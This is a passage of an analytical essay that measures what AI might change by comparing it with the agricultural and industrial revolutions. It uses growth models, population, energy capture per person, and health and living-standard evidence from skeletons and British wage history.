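Here s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output. Roodman's estimate of B for GWP since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%, compared with 100% when B is 1. This acceleration is milder than Kremer's, but output still becomes infinite at a finite date for any B above zero. In Roodman's best fit, that date is 2047, give or take 16 years. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model breaks down at some point, but he thinks growth could still become very large before then.

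He also adds random shocks whose effects carry forward, so a plague or a lucky run of inventions alters everything after it. In one of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, the economy took off by 3000 BCE. In others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. The timing of the takeoff can therefore depend heavily on chance, even when the underlying tendency is smooth.

Roodman's model predicts 19th-century growth less accurately. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, though he refitted the model each time to include the earlier growth. In his Open Philanthropy post, Roodman says this strongly suggests that 19th-century growth broke with the past.

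The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the earlier record supports a smooth acceleration. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also fits an equation like Roodman's to the population data, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later dates one by one. The exponent was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight changed the result, but mainly because of one figure, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE.

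Garfinkel also notes that a positive exponent for the whole record proves little, because an invented history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterward would yield one too. This weakens Kremer's earlier defense of his data. Kremer thought that if McEvedy and Jones had any theory in mind when they filled the gaps, it was one of jumps followed by plateaus, which should have biased the data against him. But a record built from jumps can still produce the positive relationship he found.

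The data can't establish even that population growth sped up during the farming era, because the answer depends on the estimate for 1 CE. With Kremer's 170 million, average growth rises from 0.037% a year before that date to 0.061% between then and 1500. The demographer John Durand's ranges have midpoints of 300 million for 1 CE and 510 million for 1500. With those figures and the same starting population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE, growth falls from 0.043% to 0.035%. Radiocarbon dates provide separate estimates for particular regions, though researchers dispute how well they track population.

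In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for 1 CE to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He argues that discarding them mostly returns everyone to their starting assumptions, and that a continuous acceleration is a simpler assumption than Hanson's three growth modes. He says the belief in two sudden revolutions rests on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects, and that growth rose fairly continuously after 1500, when the data are better.

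Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries would look like that too. The transfer of American crops such as maize and potatoes also increased Old World populations for reasons that had little to do with their size. He leans toward a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution, partly because it began in Britain when China was similarly advanced and had roughly thirty times as many people. This weakens an account based on the number of inventors but doesn't refute it, because Kremer's model covers the whole world, or regions without contact with each other, and doesn't predict which country will invent the most.

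Garfinkel lists several differences between industrial and farming economies, including their energy sources, education and institutions. Christiano thinks having many differences makes a sudden change harder to explain, since something would have to make all these things change together. Garfinkel replies that the changes may have triggered one another.

Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any value above zero is enough for hyperbolic growth, and Garfinkel concedes the point. Roodman adds that nobody can say which curve fits better without stating what pattern of errors each allows. But he also grants that growth may be best seen as a series of episodes, so the two disagree less than their models suggest.

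The economic historian Anton Howes suggests how world totals could rise smoothly while a particular industry changed abruptly. Each new technology gives a boost that tails off as its use spreads, and many such boosts close together can look like one smooth curve. Even an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output, because most of the economy was farming.

### What a smooth curve would do to the comparison

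If growth accelerated smoothly, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are parts of one curve rather than separate events to measure AI against, and the size of each depends on the date chosen to divide them. Moving that date from 1750 to 1500 raises the factor by which population grew in the industrial period from about 11 to 19, and lowers the factor for the farming period from 180 to 106. If AI made growth accelerate again, it would be resuming an old trend after a decades-long pause.

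One commenter on Garfinkel's essay says he would still call such AI transformative and would worry about it just as much. That is reasonable, but it means judging AI by how fast it changed the world rather than by comparison with the two revolutions.

The dispute matters less for forecasting. Christiano says his view of whether growth will soon accelerate is roughly "maybe, maybe not", and that Garfinkel's evidence wouldn't change it. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, a natural estimate of the chance of another jump, at any time in the future, is above 50%.

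### Why population stopped tracking output

Kremer's fuller model explains why output began to grow faster than population. A larger population produces ideas more quickly, but population can grow only so fast, so output eventually outpaces it and income per person begins to rise. When incomes are low, extra income leads to more surviving children, but at higher incomes parents tend to have fewer, partly because their time is worth more and they spend more on education. Population growth then slows while technology continues to improve.

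The population growth rate has fallen by about half since its 1968 peak, but output has kept growing. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the population rose by only about a quarter. Before 1800, the population would have nearly doubled if output had doubled.

Population also no longer measures how many people the world could support. In a Malthusian economy, population grows until it reaches the limit of the food supply, so its size roughly measures how many people the land and technology can feed. Once parents choose to have fewer children than they could afford, that limit can rise without the population growing. AI that greatly increased food production might not increase the population, and if it made people richer, they might have even fewer children.

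Taken literally, the comparison would require the world's population to reach about 90 billion to match industry's factor of 11, and about 1.4 trillion to match farming's factor of 180. Few people who compare AI with the revolutions can have increases that large in mind.

### Copies as added people

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* brings population back into the discussion by imagining a different way to produce people. The Duplicator is a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever steps inside. In Karnofsky's version, each copy starts with the original's skills and memories and costs something to make. He uses the machine as a simplified stand-in for advanced AI or for digital people, his term for detailed computer simulations of people.

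Raising a child takes years, and richer parents no longer have more children. With the machine, more output could again lead to more people. This is the feedback loop that Davidson expects AI systems to restore.

Karnofsky gives a numerical example. A hundred people produce 100 units of goods a year, every ten units are enough to make one copy of a person, and the group's ideas raise productivity by 5%. The next year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in all, which is enough to make more copies than the year before. The acceleration takes a while to notice, but the numbers eventually grow too large for his spreadsheet. When he has population grow at a fixed exponential rate instead, the spreadsheet runs for about 1,000 years without this problem. He suggests that a real economy with a Duplicator could double every year or every month until it ran short of some basic resource.

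In Kremer's equations, copies can replace people because they use up output and find ideas. It is less clear that they would find as many ideas. Kremer's simple model gives each person the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, but a thousand copies of one researcher might well have the same idea. Karnofsky expects copies to diverge by studying different fields or living different lives. He also notes that technological progress speeds up only if the number of minds grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

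AI systems are harder to count than people. Karnofsky allows for temporary copies and for copies that run at different speeds, and a census has no obvious rule for counting a worker that exists for an hour or thinks a hundred times as fast as a person. Counting each system as the number of human workers it replaces would give a useful measure of labor, but a ninefold increase in that measure would not mean that the world had any more people.

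In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky says growth could accelerate if people could either copy or automate the work that makes the economy grow. Automating that work doesn't add people to the world. If automation is enough to accelerate growth, then population is only one of the causes of economic growth, and the comparison measures growth rather than population.

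Digital people would have a better claim to be counted, because Karnofsky imagines them as people who happen to run on computers. If they count for their own sake, a trillion of them would increase the population on the scale that farming did. Roodman speculates that a future measure of GWP might include the welfare of artificial minds, which would presumably far outnumber humans. Whether to count AI systems that do people's work without being simulations of people depends on whether they have lives that matter, so the same machines producing the same goods could multiply the world's population a hundredfold or leave it unchanged.

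## Energy captured per person

Measuring energy avoids the need to decide which AI systems count as people, because an electricity meter gives the same reading whether or not the machine using the power has a life that matters. It also allows a forager's campfire, a Roman pottery kiln and a data center to be compared in one unit, without guessing what each would have cost in today's money.

In *Social Development* (2010), the historian Ian Morris treats energy capture as the foundation of a society's ability to get things done. People need roughly 2,000 kilocalories (kcal) of food a day to stay alive and able to work, and everything else they do, from weaving cloth to fighting a war, takes more energy. His later paper, *Prosperity in the very long run*, argues that every idea of prosperity also rests on energy, because people turn their surplus into whatever makes them feel prosperous, such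 as hospitals, churches or stocks and bonds. Vaclav Smil, a scientist who writes about the history of energy, similarly calls energy the only universal currency, since nothing happens unless energy changes from one form to another.

Morris goes further than Smil's physical point. According to *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, The Human Journey's summary of his 2015 book, he thinks foraging, farming and fossil fuels each "determine" or at least "limit" the kinds of society people can build. The claim about limits is much easier to defend. But even if everything takes energy, the amount of energy may be a poor guide to how much gets done, since a surgeon, for example, burns fewer calories in an afternoon than a man splitting logs.

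### What Morris counts and how he reconstructs it

Morris counts food, fuel and raw materials broadly. Food includes animal feed, and fuel includes wind, water and nuclear power as well as wood, coal, oil and gas. Raw materials are whatever people use for building, clothing, pots and metalwork. A kilocalorie is the same as a calorie on a food label.

The amount of energy each person can use as food is limited. People who eat much more than 3,000 kcal a day for long become ill, although a meat-heavy diet represents about 10,000 kcal a day because producing one calorie of meat takes about ten calories of feed. Other uses of energy have no such limit. The simplest tropical foraging societies capture a total of 4,000 to 5,000 kcal per person per day, while Americans in 2000 captured about 230,000.

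Because of this distinction, Morris disagrees with the economist Gregory Clark, who holds that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BCE. Morris accepts that extra food mostly led to population growth, as in a Malthusian economy. But sturdier houses, better pots and metal tools accumulated over the millennia, and a measure of food alone excludes them.

Morris starts from a diagram that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in *Scientific American* in 1971. Cook gave rough figures for six kinds of society, without naming his sources. He put the farmers of southwest Asia around 5000 BCE at 12,000 kcal, those of northwest Europe around 1400 CE at 26,000, and western Europeans around 1860 at 77,000. Morris uses Cook's numbers to set the order of magnitude and then adjusts them for particular places and dates.

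He begins with the best-documented periods. For 2000 he uses international statistics, and for 1900 and 1800 he combines estimates of fossil fuel, wood and population. For Rome he starts from studies of wages and output, but thinks they leave out most of the fuel and building materials. The archaeological evidence includes large houses, shipwrecks, lead pollution and a dump outside Rome that contains the remains of 25 million oil jars. He infers that Romans in Italy used about four times as much energy for other purposes as they took in as food. For the end of the Ice Age, he argues for a figure of about 4,000 kcal per person, because people with much less would have left poorer remains than archaeologists have found, and people with much more would have left richer ones.

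Morris's estimates for the long stretches between these dates depend heavily on judgment. He lowers Cook's figure for 5000 BCE from 12,000 to 8,000 kcal, partly because archaeologists now think farming developed more slowly than Cook may have assumed. He also calculates that if Cook were right, plausible growth afterward would have brought the Bronze Age Near East almost to the Roman level by 1200 BCE, which he finds very improbable. He admits he has "no firm basis" for the rise of 1,000 kcal that he assigns to the last foragers. His early curve is therefore smooth partly because of his view of what a reasonable curve would look like.

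| Date | Western core (kcal per person per day) | Energy points | Total index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 5,000 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 5000 BCE | 8,000 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 | 33.8 | 43.3 |
| 700 | 25,000 | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| 1700 | 32,000 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 41.4 | 50.6 |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 100.3 | 170.2 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 250.0 | 906.4 |

The "core" is the part of the West that Morris judges most developed at the time. It moves from southwest Asia to Roman Italy, later to northwest Europe, and by 2000 to the United States.

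Morris thinks any systematic error in the energy figures is probably within 20%. For his wider index, he says the margin is probably under 10% and definitely under 20%. He estimates this margin by raising every Western score and lowering every Eastern one by the same percentage, or the reverse, and asking whether historians could believe the result. At 20%, Rome in 1 CE scores within five points of industrial Japan in 1900, which he rules out. The test relies on much the same historical judgment that produced the scores, so it checks their consistency more than their accuracy. Even if the true energy figure for 1800 were 20% higher and the one for 2000 were 20% lower, energy per person would still have quadrupled between those dates.

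Smil's estimate for Rome falls far outside Morris's margin. In *Why America Is Not a New Rome* (2010), Smil suggests that Americans use thirty to fifty times as much energy as Romans did, which Morris converts to between 4,600 and 7,700 kcal per Roman per day. Morris's figure is at least four times as high. He replies that Smil's number can't account for the goods archaeologists dig up, and that it conflicts with Smil's own earlier data on how much wood preindustrial people burned. The reply is fairly convincing. But if Smil were right, Romans would have captured little more energy than foragers, and most of the rise Morris finds in the ancient world would not have happened.

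### The social development index

Morris thinks energy alone is too simple a measure, so his index also includes organization, war-making capacity and information technology. He measures organization by the size of the largest city. Information technology covers how many people can read, write and calculate, and what tools they have for storing and sending information.

The society that led on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for it, and other societies get points in proportion. Americans led on energy with 230,000 kcal, so each point represents 920 kcal. Tokyo led on organization with 26.4 million people, and the West gets 156 points for New York's 16.7 million. Morris weights the four traits equally, following the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who saw no obvious reason to prefer one trait to another. Total scores can exceed 1,000, and Morris expects both East and West to pass 5,000 by 2100.

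The index weights its components equally in 2000, which gives energy most of the points in earlier periods. In 1800, energy supplied 41 of the West's 51 points, while war-making and information technology together supplied less than one. For most of history, the index therefore measures little more than energy. During the 20th century, energy capture per person rose 2.5-fold, but the score for war-making rose fifty-fold and the score for information technology rose nearly eighty-fold. Morris cites this divergence as his reason for not relying on energy alone.

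### The ceiling on farming economies

Energy captured per person in the Western core rose by a factor of 7.6 between 10,000 BCE and 1800, and by a factor of six in the next two centuries. The factors are similar, but the average doubling time fell from about 4,000 years to 77.

Morris's estimates rise only slowly with the arrival of farming. They increase by perhaps a quarter during the change from foraging to farming in southwest Asia, which he thinks took about 2,000 years. Most of the later gain came as people learned to use plows, carts and metal tools, and built states and empires. Growth then stopped, and the Roman figure of 31,000 kcal is only 3% below the one for 1700. Morris finds a similar limit in China, which reached about 30,500 kcal in 1200 and 31,000 in 1600.

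The economic historian E. A. Wrigley offers an explanation for such a limit in *The Path to Sustained Growth*. He calls economies before the Industrial Revolution "organic" because nearly all their energy came from plants. People and draft animals supplied most of the mechanical power, wood supplied heat, and smelters burned charcoal to make iron. The food, fodder and wood all had to be grown on the land, so raising more sheep left less land for grain, and making more iron required more woodland.

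Muscles also waste much of the energy they receive. In Wrigley's example, a man needs at least 1,500 kcal a day to stay alive, which leaves at most 1,000 for work if he eats 2,500 and 2,000 if he eats 3,500. A 40% increase in food doubles the work he can do, and a cut in food reduces it just as disproportionately.

Wrigley also estimates the upper limit on the energy plants could have supplied. The sunlight that reaches England and Wales each year carries about as much energy as 16 billion tons of coal. If plants everywhere captured 0.35% of it, they would store the equivalent of 56 million tons. The real limit was far lower because much of the land was too steep or barren to farm, crop yields were poor, and some fields lay fallow each year.

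Coal removed this limit because it had built up over millions of years, so the amount people could burn in a year didn't depend on that year's plant growth. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, Wrigley puts coal consumption in England and Wales in the 1850s at 1,689,100 terajoules a year. That is the energy in about 58 million tons of coal, and slightly more than his theoretical maximum for all the plants in the country combined. An acre of woodland yields roughly a ton of dry wood a year, and two tons of dry wood give about as much heat as one ton of coal. Replacing the coal with firewood would therefore have taken about 115 million acres of woodland, about three times the area of England and Wales.

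For a long time, coal supplied only heat. People burned it at home and used it to boil brine and heat dye vats, while muscle still did most of the mechanical work. The steam engine turned heat into motion, and once engines were efficient enough to drive factories and trains, coal could supply mechanical work as well. Wrigley dates the completion of the Industrial Revolution to that point, in the middle of the 19th century.

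He regards the Neolithic revolution as a major advance in energy capture that still left people limited by plant growth. On this account, farming let people take a larger share of each year's growth, whereas industry gave them a source of energy that did not depend on it. To match the industrial revolution in kind, AI would have to open up a new source of energy or make an existing one vastly easier to use, and running the present system more efficiently would not be enough.

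### People times energy per person

A society's total energy capture is its population multiplied by the energy each person captures:

E = P × e

Here E is the total energy captured, P is the number of people and e is the energy captured per person. If the population triples and each person captures twice as much, the total rises sixfold. Counting doublings makes the contributions of P and e easier to compare, because the doublings of P and the doublings of e add up to the doublings of E.

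| Period | Rise in population | Rise in energy per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1750 | 180 times (7.5 doublings) | 7 times (2.8 doublings) |
| 1750 to recent times | 11 times (3.5 doublings) | 6.6 times (2.7 doublings) |
| England, 1560s to 1850s | 5.5 times (2.5 doublings) | 5.1 times (2.4 doublings) |

The first two rows combine Kremer's estimates of world population with Morris's estimates of energy captured per person in the Western core, using 35,000 kcal for 1750 and ending the energy series in 2000. Most of the world captured less energy per person than the core, so the rows probably overstate the average person's gain. Even so, farming mainly multiplied the population, while industry also multiplied energy per person and stood out for how quickly it did so while the population was growing faster than ever.

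Wrigley's figures for England avoid this mixture of regions. Total energy use rose 28-fold, from 65,130 terajoules a year to 1,835,300. That is about 4.8 doublings, and population growth accounts for about half of them. Energy per person rose from about 14,000 kcal a day to 72,000. Both per-person figures are slightly high because the energy totals include Wales and the population figures do not.

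Wrigley's later figure for England is close to Cook's 77,000 for 1860, but his earlier one is only about half of what Morris gives for the Western core in 1500 or 1600. Part of the gap arises because Wrigley does not count raw materials and because England was then on the economic edge of Europe. The gap is still a reason to treat Morris's preindustrial levels as uncertain. If they are too high, he understates how much industrialization raised energy capture.

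### Leading regions, welfare and efficiency

Morris chose leading regions to explain why the West came to dominate the world. The choice makes sense for that purpose but is less suited to measuring a worldwide revolution. The sixfold rise after 1800 is measured from France and Britain at the start to the United States at the end. In the Eastern core, which moves from China to Japan, energy per person rose only from 36,000 to 104,000 kcal, a little under threefold.

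The timing differs too. Coal overtook firewood in England in the early 17th century, but Smil estimates that it did so worldwide only in the late 19th, according to *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, a post on the blog Soft Machines. Wrigley notes that Italy in the 1860s still used energy much as Tudor England had. AI could likewise transform one country's energy use generations before it changed the world average, so a forecaster who uses this measure has to specify whether they mean one country or the world.

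More energy does not necessarily mean a better life. Morris insists that his index does not show whether people are happier or luckier. His figure for energy captured per person in the West rises by almost a fifth between 1700 and 1800, yet he cites evidence that real wages in northwest Europe probably fell between 1750 and 1800, while employers kept and reinvested much of the gain. Wrigley writes that every increase in the power to produce has brought an equal increase in the power to destroy, and gives the atomic bomb as an example. He also doubts that gains that depend on burning fossil fuels will last.

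Efficiency creates a different problem, because people can get more from less energy. A heat pump can keep a house as warm as a gas boiler with much less energy, so a country that switched to heat pumps could move down Morris's energy scale without anyone being colder. In 2000, Japan scored 113 points for energy against 250 for the United States, but few people would have called Japan less than half as developed. This matters particularly for AI, which might cut waste in heating, transport and manufacturing before it created much new demand for energy.

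### AI on the same scale

The world's data centers reportedly used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a kilowatt-hour is about 860 kcal. Shared among 8.2 billion people, this comes to:

(485 × 10⁹ × 860) / (8.2 × 10⁹ × 365) ≈ 140 kcal per person per day

That is roughly the energy in a slice and a half of bread, and it would count for 0.15 points on Morris's index. AI uses only part of it, since data centers also store files, stream video and run ordinary business software.

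The conversion could understate the total in two ways. First, Morris counts the fuel that people burn, and power stations lose much of that energy as heat. If fuel-burning stations with an efficiency of 40% supplied all the electricity, the figure would be about 350 kcal per person per day. Second, he measures leading regions, where data centers are concentrated. If the United States used half of the world total, each American's share would be about 1,700 kcal of electricity per day, less than 1% of the 230,000 kcal that Americans captured in 2000. AI's present energy use is therefore far below the scale of either revolution, but it may be a poor guide to AI's later effects, just as the number of steam engines in 1750 would have been a poor guide to industry in 1900.

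To match industry's sixfold rise, AI would have to raise energy capture in the leading region from 230,000 to about 1.4 million kcal per person per day. Data centers alone are unlikely to do that, so the argument that AI could get there depends on machines that do physical work. If AI-run robots could mine ore, make solar panels and build power stations, factories and more robots, energy capture could grow about as fast as those machines could reproduce themselves. This is Davidson's feedback loop with power stations included. A shortage of engineers and construction workers would no longer slow the loop, though shortages of land, minerals or permits still might.

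Sunlight would not be the first limit. The historian Paul Warde (2024), in *The organic economy*, puts the solar energy that reaches a hectare at over 50,000 gigajoules a year, of which plants convert about 0.1%. A person who captured 1.4 million kcal a day would use about 2,100 gigajoules a year. Plants would need about 42 hectares to supply that. Solar panels that converted a fifth of the sunlight would need about a fifth of a hectare, not counting the gaps between them. Panels for everyone alive would cover an area about the size of Russia. That is physically possible, but it is hard to imagine people agreeing to it, and unclear what they would want so much energy for.

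Energy per person could also fall while AI transformed the world, and Karnofsky's Duplicator could look like a collapse on this measure. Suppose a trillion digital people each ran on 100 watts, or about 2,000 kcal a day. Total energy use would rise enormously, but if digital people counted as people, average use would drop below the 4,000 kcal a day of Ice Age foragers.

Other large changes might hardly affect energy use. On Morris's own index, the West's score could reach 5,000 by 2100 with energy capture and city size still at their 2000 levels, if war-making and information technology each rose about ninefold, far less than either rose during the 20th century. Kokotajlo imagines a system gaining decisive influence over a government for a million dollars a day. Even if all of that money went on electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the system would add only about one kilocalorie a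 day to the energy captured per person worldwide.

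## Human health, income and freedom

Energy capture is also one of the six measures in Muehlhauser's 2017 report on the Industrial Revolution, the fullest attempt so far to measure how much that revolution improved people's lives. He listed the aspects of life that seemed most fundamental to him, then looked for measures of them that scholars had estimated back to about 1000 BCE.

| Measure | What it stands for | Why he chose it |
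|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Physical health | It combines the effects of hunger, disease, violence and accidents |
| GDP per person | Economic well-being | Higher output lets people buy more and pays for education and health care |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Economic well-being | $500 helps someone living on $2 a day more than someone living on $50,000 a year |
| Energy capture per person | Power to live as one wants | More energy makes almost any goal easier to reach |
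| War-making capacity | Technological power | A society that can fly bombs around the world can also fly people and goods |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Political freedom | Democracies tend to respond more to their citizens and protect their rights better |

He estimates that world life expectancy may have shifted by about 5 years before industrialization, and then rose by about 36 years by 2000. He cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States.

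Part of the contrast comes from how he drew the charts. For life expectancy before industry, he used a slowly rising line to represent historians' view that it fluctuated between 25 and 30 years. He did much the same for extreme poverty, where the more precise estimates begin in 1820. His source on democracy begins in 1800, when 0.69% of people lived in democracies, and he entered zero for every earlier year. These three lines would look flat before 1800 even if something large had happened. His judgment is probably right, since every estimate of ancient or medieval life expectancy he found was below 45 years, but the lines aren't independent evidence that no earlier event came close.

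Muehlhauser assumes that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of the gains, though he calls this assumption "quite plausibly wrong." Some of the improvement in health clearly had other sources. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine, for instance, which he tested in 1796, did not depend on steam power. If a farming society would eventually have made many of the same medical advances, industry contributed less than the charts suggest.

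Changes in freedom are even harder to attribute to the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser thinks the share of people not enslaved might be the best measure of freedom, but he gave up trying to estimate that share over time. Serfdom had replaced slavery in much of northern Europe by the late Middle Ages, while slavery flourished in the Islamic world. Britain's later campaign against slavery coincided with the end of its Industrial Revolution. But industry increased the demand for slave labor, because British mills bought much of their cotton from American plantations. The U.S. census counted about 0.9 million enslaved people in 1800 and nearly 4 million in 1860.

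He found no usable long-run data for two items on his list, subjective well-being (which includes happiness and a sense of purpose) and social well-being (which includes trust and good relationships). He thinks it is hard to say whether happiness rose along with everything else. People who live today in conditions like those before industrialization report much lower well-being than most, but people adapt to their circumstances, and perhaps most people in the past had adapted to theirs.

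Although he left the agricultural revolution off his charts, he calls it the "best contender" for a change of similar size. He considered adult height as a measure but dropped it because he couldn't estimate a preindustrial world average with enough confidence. We can still learn more about early farmers from height than from any other measure, since bones survive from long before anyone kept records.

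### What early farmers' bones reveal

Children who go hungry or fall ill tend to grow less. Archaeologists can estimate a person's adult height from the long bones of the arms and legs, and use it as a rough guide to childhood health. By this measure, early farmers did badly in many places. In past studies, they were about 10 cm shorter than earlier foragers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean, and *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* cites a fall of about 9 cm for men in South Asia.

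But height also depends heavily on genes, and much of Europe's early farming population descended from migrants. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to show that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply when farming arrived. A farmer may therefore have been short because of ancestry rather than poor health.

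Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate genetic from non-genetic causes of changes in height. They studied 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago, and compared each person's height, estimated from their bones, with the height predicted from their DNA. Relative to earlier foragers, people of the Neolithic period, when farming reached Europe, were 3.82 cm shorter than their DNA predicted. Later Europeans gradually regained 3.27 cm of this by the Iron Age.

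The result is suggestive but too weak to settle the matter by itself. If there had been no real difference, a gap of at least 3.82 cm would still have appeared by chance about 4% of the time. When the researchers also allowed for each person's wider ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and that probability rose to 12%. The sample is also small, with only 24 of the 160 people in a 2021 preprint by Marciniak and colleagues dating from before farming. The DNA score in that version explains only about 4% of the variation in height, so it probably misses much of what people inherited.

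In a much larger collection of skeletons, changes in height match the start of farming less closely. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, measured 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. In most regions, average height began to fall before people took up farming, reached its lowest point between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago, and then recovered. In the Levant, where farming began earliest, men became shorter between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, and their height then stayed fairly steady for about 6,000 years. In central and northern Europe, people grew taller in the millennia after farming arrived, around the time that the inherited ability to digest milk as an adult was becoming more common.

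Regional studies also find that recovery was slow. Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023), in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, estimated height for 361 people from Italy and the surrounding islands. Height had been declining for millennia, fell faster from about 9,000 years ago and reached its minimum about 6,500 years ago. The faster decline seems to have started before farming, which arrived about 8,100 years ago. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and found stunted growth after farming began, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

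Farming could have stunted growth in several ways. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* mentions less animal protein, a narrower range of nutrients, a greater risk of famine and more infection in permanent settlements. Infection can slow growth even when a child has enough to eat, because the immune system uses energy that would otherwise go into growing. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites research which found that even a mild rise in immune activity halved the growth rate of Shuar children in Amazonian Ecuador, whose families forage and garden.

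Early farmers' remains tend to have more of two other signs of childhood stress: porous bone in the skull and eye sockets, and grooves that form when illness or hunger interrupts the growth of tooth enamel. Farming may also have meant more work. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports that children in farming societies generally start work earlier than hunter-gatherer children, and that among the Agta of the Philippines, people who spend more time farming have less time to sit and rest.

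### The osteological paradox

*The Osteological Paradox* (Wood, Milner and colleagues, 1992) challenged the assumption that sicker-looking skeletons come from sicker populations, which underlies the skeletal evidence that farming harmed health. Bone takes time to react to disease, so a frail child who dies within days leaves a skeleton with no sign of illness, while a stronger child who survives the same disease may carry its marks for life.

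Suppose an infection strikes 100 forager children and 100 farm children, and kills 60 of the foragers and 30 of the farmers before it can mark their bones. If every survivor has lasting marks, 40 forager skeletons and 70 farmer skeletons will show them. The farmers will look less healthy even though the infection killed half as many of their children. Average adult height can mislead in the same way, because children stunted by illness lower it only if they survive to adulthood.

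*From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a review, treats the paradox as unresolved and describes attempts to check what the marks mean by comparing them with age at death. Among Ancestral Puebloans in the American Southwest, people with enamel grooves had a higher risk of dying. In medieval London, people with active bone lesions tended to die earlier than their peers, while those with healed lesions tended to live longer. So some marks do indicate poor health, but researchers who count healed and active lesions together may draw the wrong conclusion.

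Population growth doesn't settle the question either. Parkinson and colleagues find that the number of people in the central Mediterranean rose sharply once farming arrived, but this could be because women had more children, fewer children died, or both. Farming probably made childhood harder in many places, but how much harder varied a great deal, and some of the hardship had causes that predated farming.

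Early farmers' loss of height was also small compared with later gains. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, average height in Belgium rose by about 1 cm per decade between 1830 and 1980, or about 15 cm in total. That is roughly four times the shortfall that Marciniak and colleagues found among early farmers. This crude comparison suggests that farming harmed health much less than the industrial era improved it.

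### Living standards in industrial Britain

Industrialization was slow to help most people, even in Britain. Muehlhauser notes that it usually took several decades to improve ordinary people's lives, and historians still disagree about how people fared in the meantime.

Handloom weavers are the best-known losers of the Industrial Revolution. When new machines began spinning cotton cheaply in the 1770s, many people who had spun yarn at home could switch to weaving. A generation later, the power loom could do the work of 10 to 20 hand weavers, and it created relatively few new jobs. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that handloom weavers in the English cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 in 1820. Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so the weavers' purchasing power fell less than their earnings did. Factory workers'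 wages, adjusted for prices, grew little between 1806 and 1835.

The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery as he watched this happen. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but two years later he added a chapter to his main work conceding that it could leave workers worse off.

The economic historian Robert Allen found a similar lag across the whole workforce. In his 2009 paper *Engels' Pause*, he estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%. Much of the difference went to owners of capital as profit. After 1840, wages grew faster than output per worker and by 1900 had more than doubled.

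The economic historians Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson were more optimistic, calculating in 1983 that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. But Charles Feinstein rebuilt the wage and price data in 1998 and concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living had improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark later produced a more optimistic series for building workers, and Allen challenged the prices Clark used. Much of this disagreement is about what workers paid for food, rent and clothing.

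Even Feinstein's low figure is compatible with a large benefit from industry. Britain's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, which in a Malthusian economy should have pushed wages down. If wages would otherwise have fallen by a third, keeping them level was a considerable benefit, although workers would not have felt better off.

Wages also don't measure living conditions. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. It was around 40 for England and Wales as a whole. People kept moving to the cities, partly because they could earn more there.

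Height data seem to support the pessimists, though they may be biased. Roderick Floud and colleagues found from military records that recruits born around the middle of the century were shorter than those born a generation earlier. Howard Bodenhorn and colleagues have since objected that the army relied on volunteers, and that taller and healthier men may have stopped enlisting as civilian jobs improved. The average height of recruits would then fall even if the population's didn't. Historians working from army records face much the same selection problem as archaeologists working from cemeteries.

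The two revolutions may therefore have had opposite effects on the people who lived through them. Farming probably worsened health in many regions for a very long time. Industry kept the average British worker's wages about the same or raised them somewhat for two generations, while making the big cities deadlier and ruining some trades. It later made nearly everyone much better off.

### Whether AI would hurt people first

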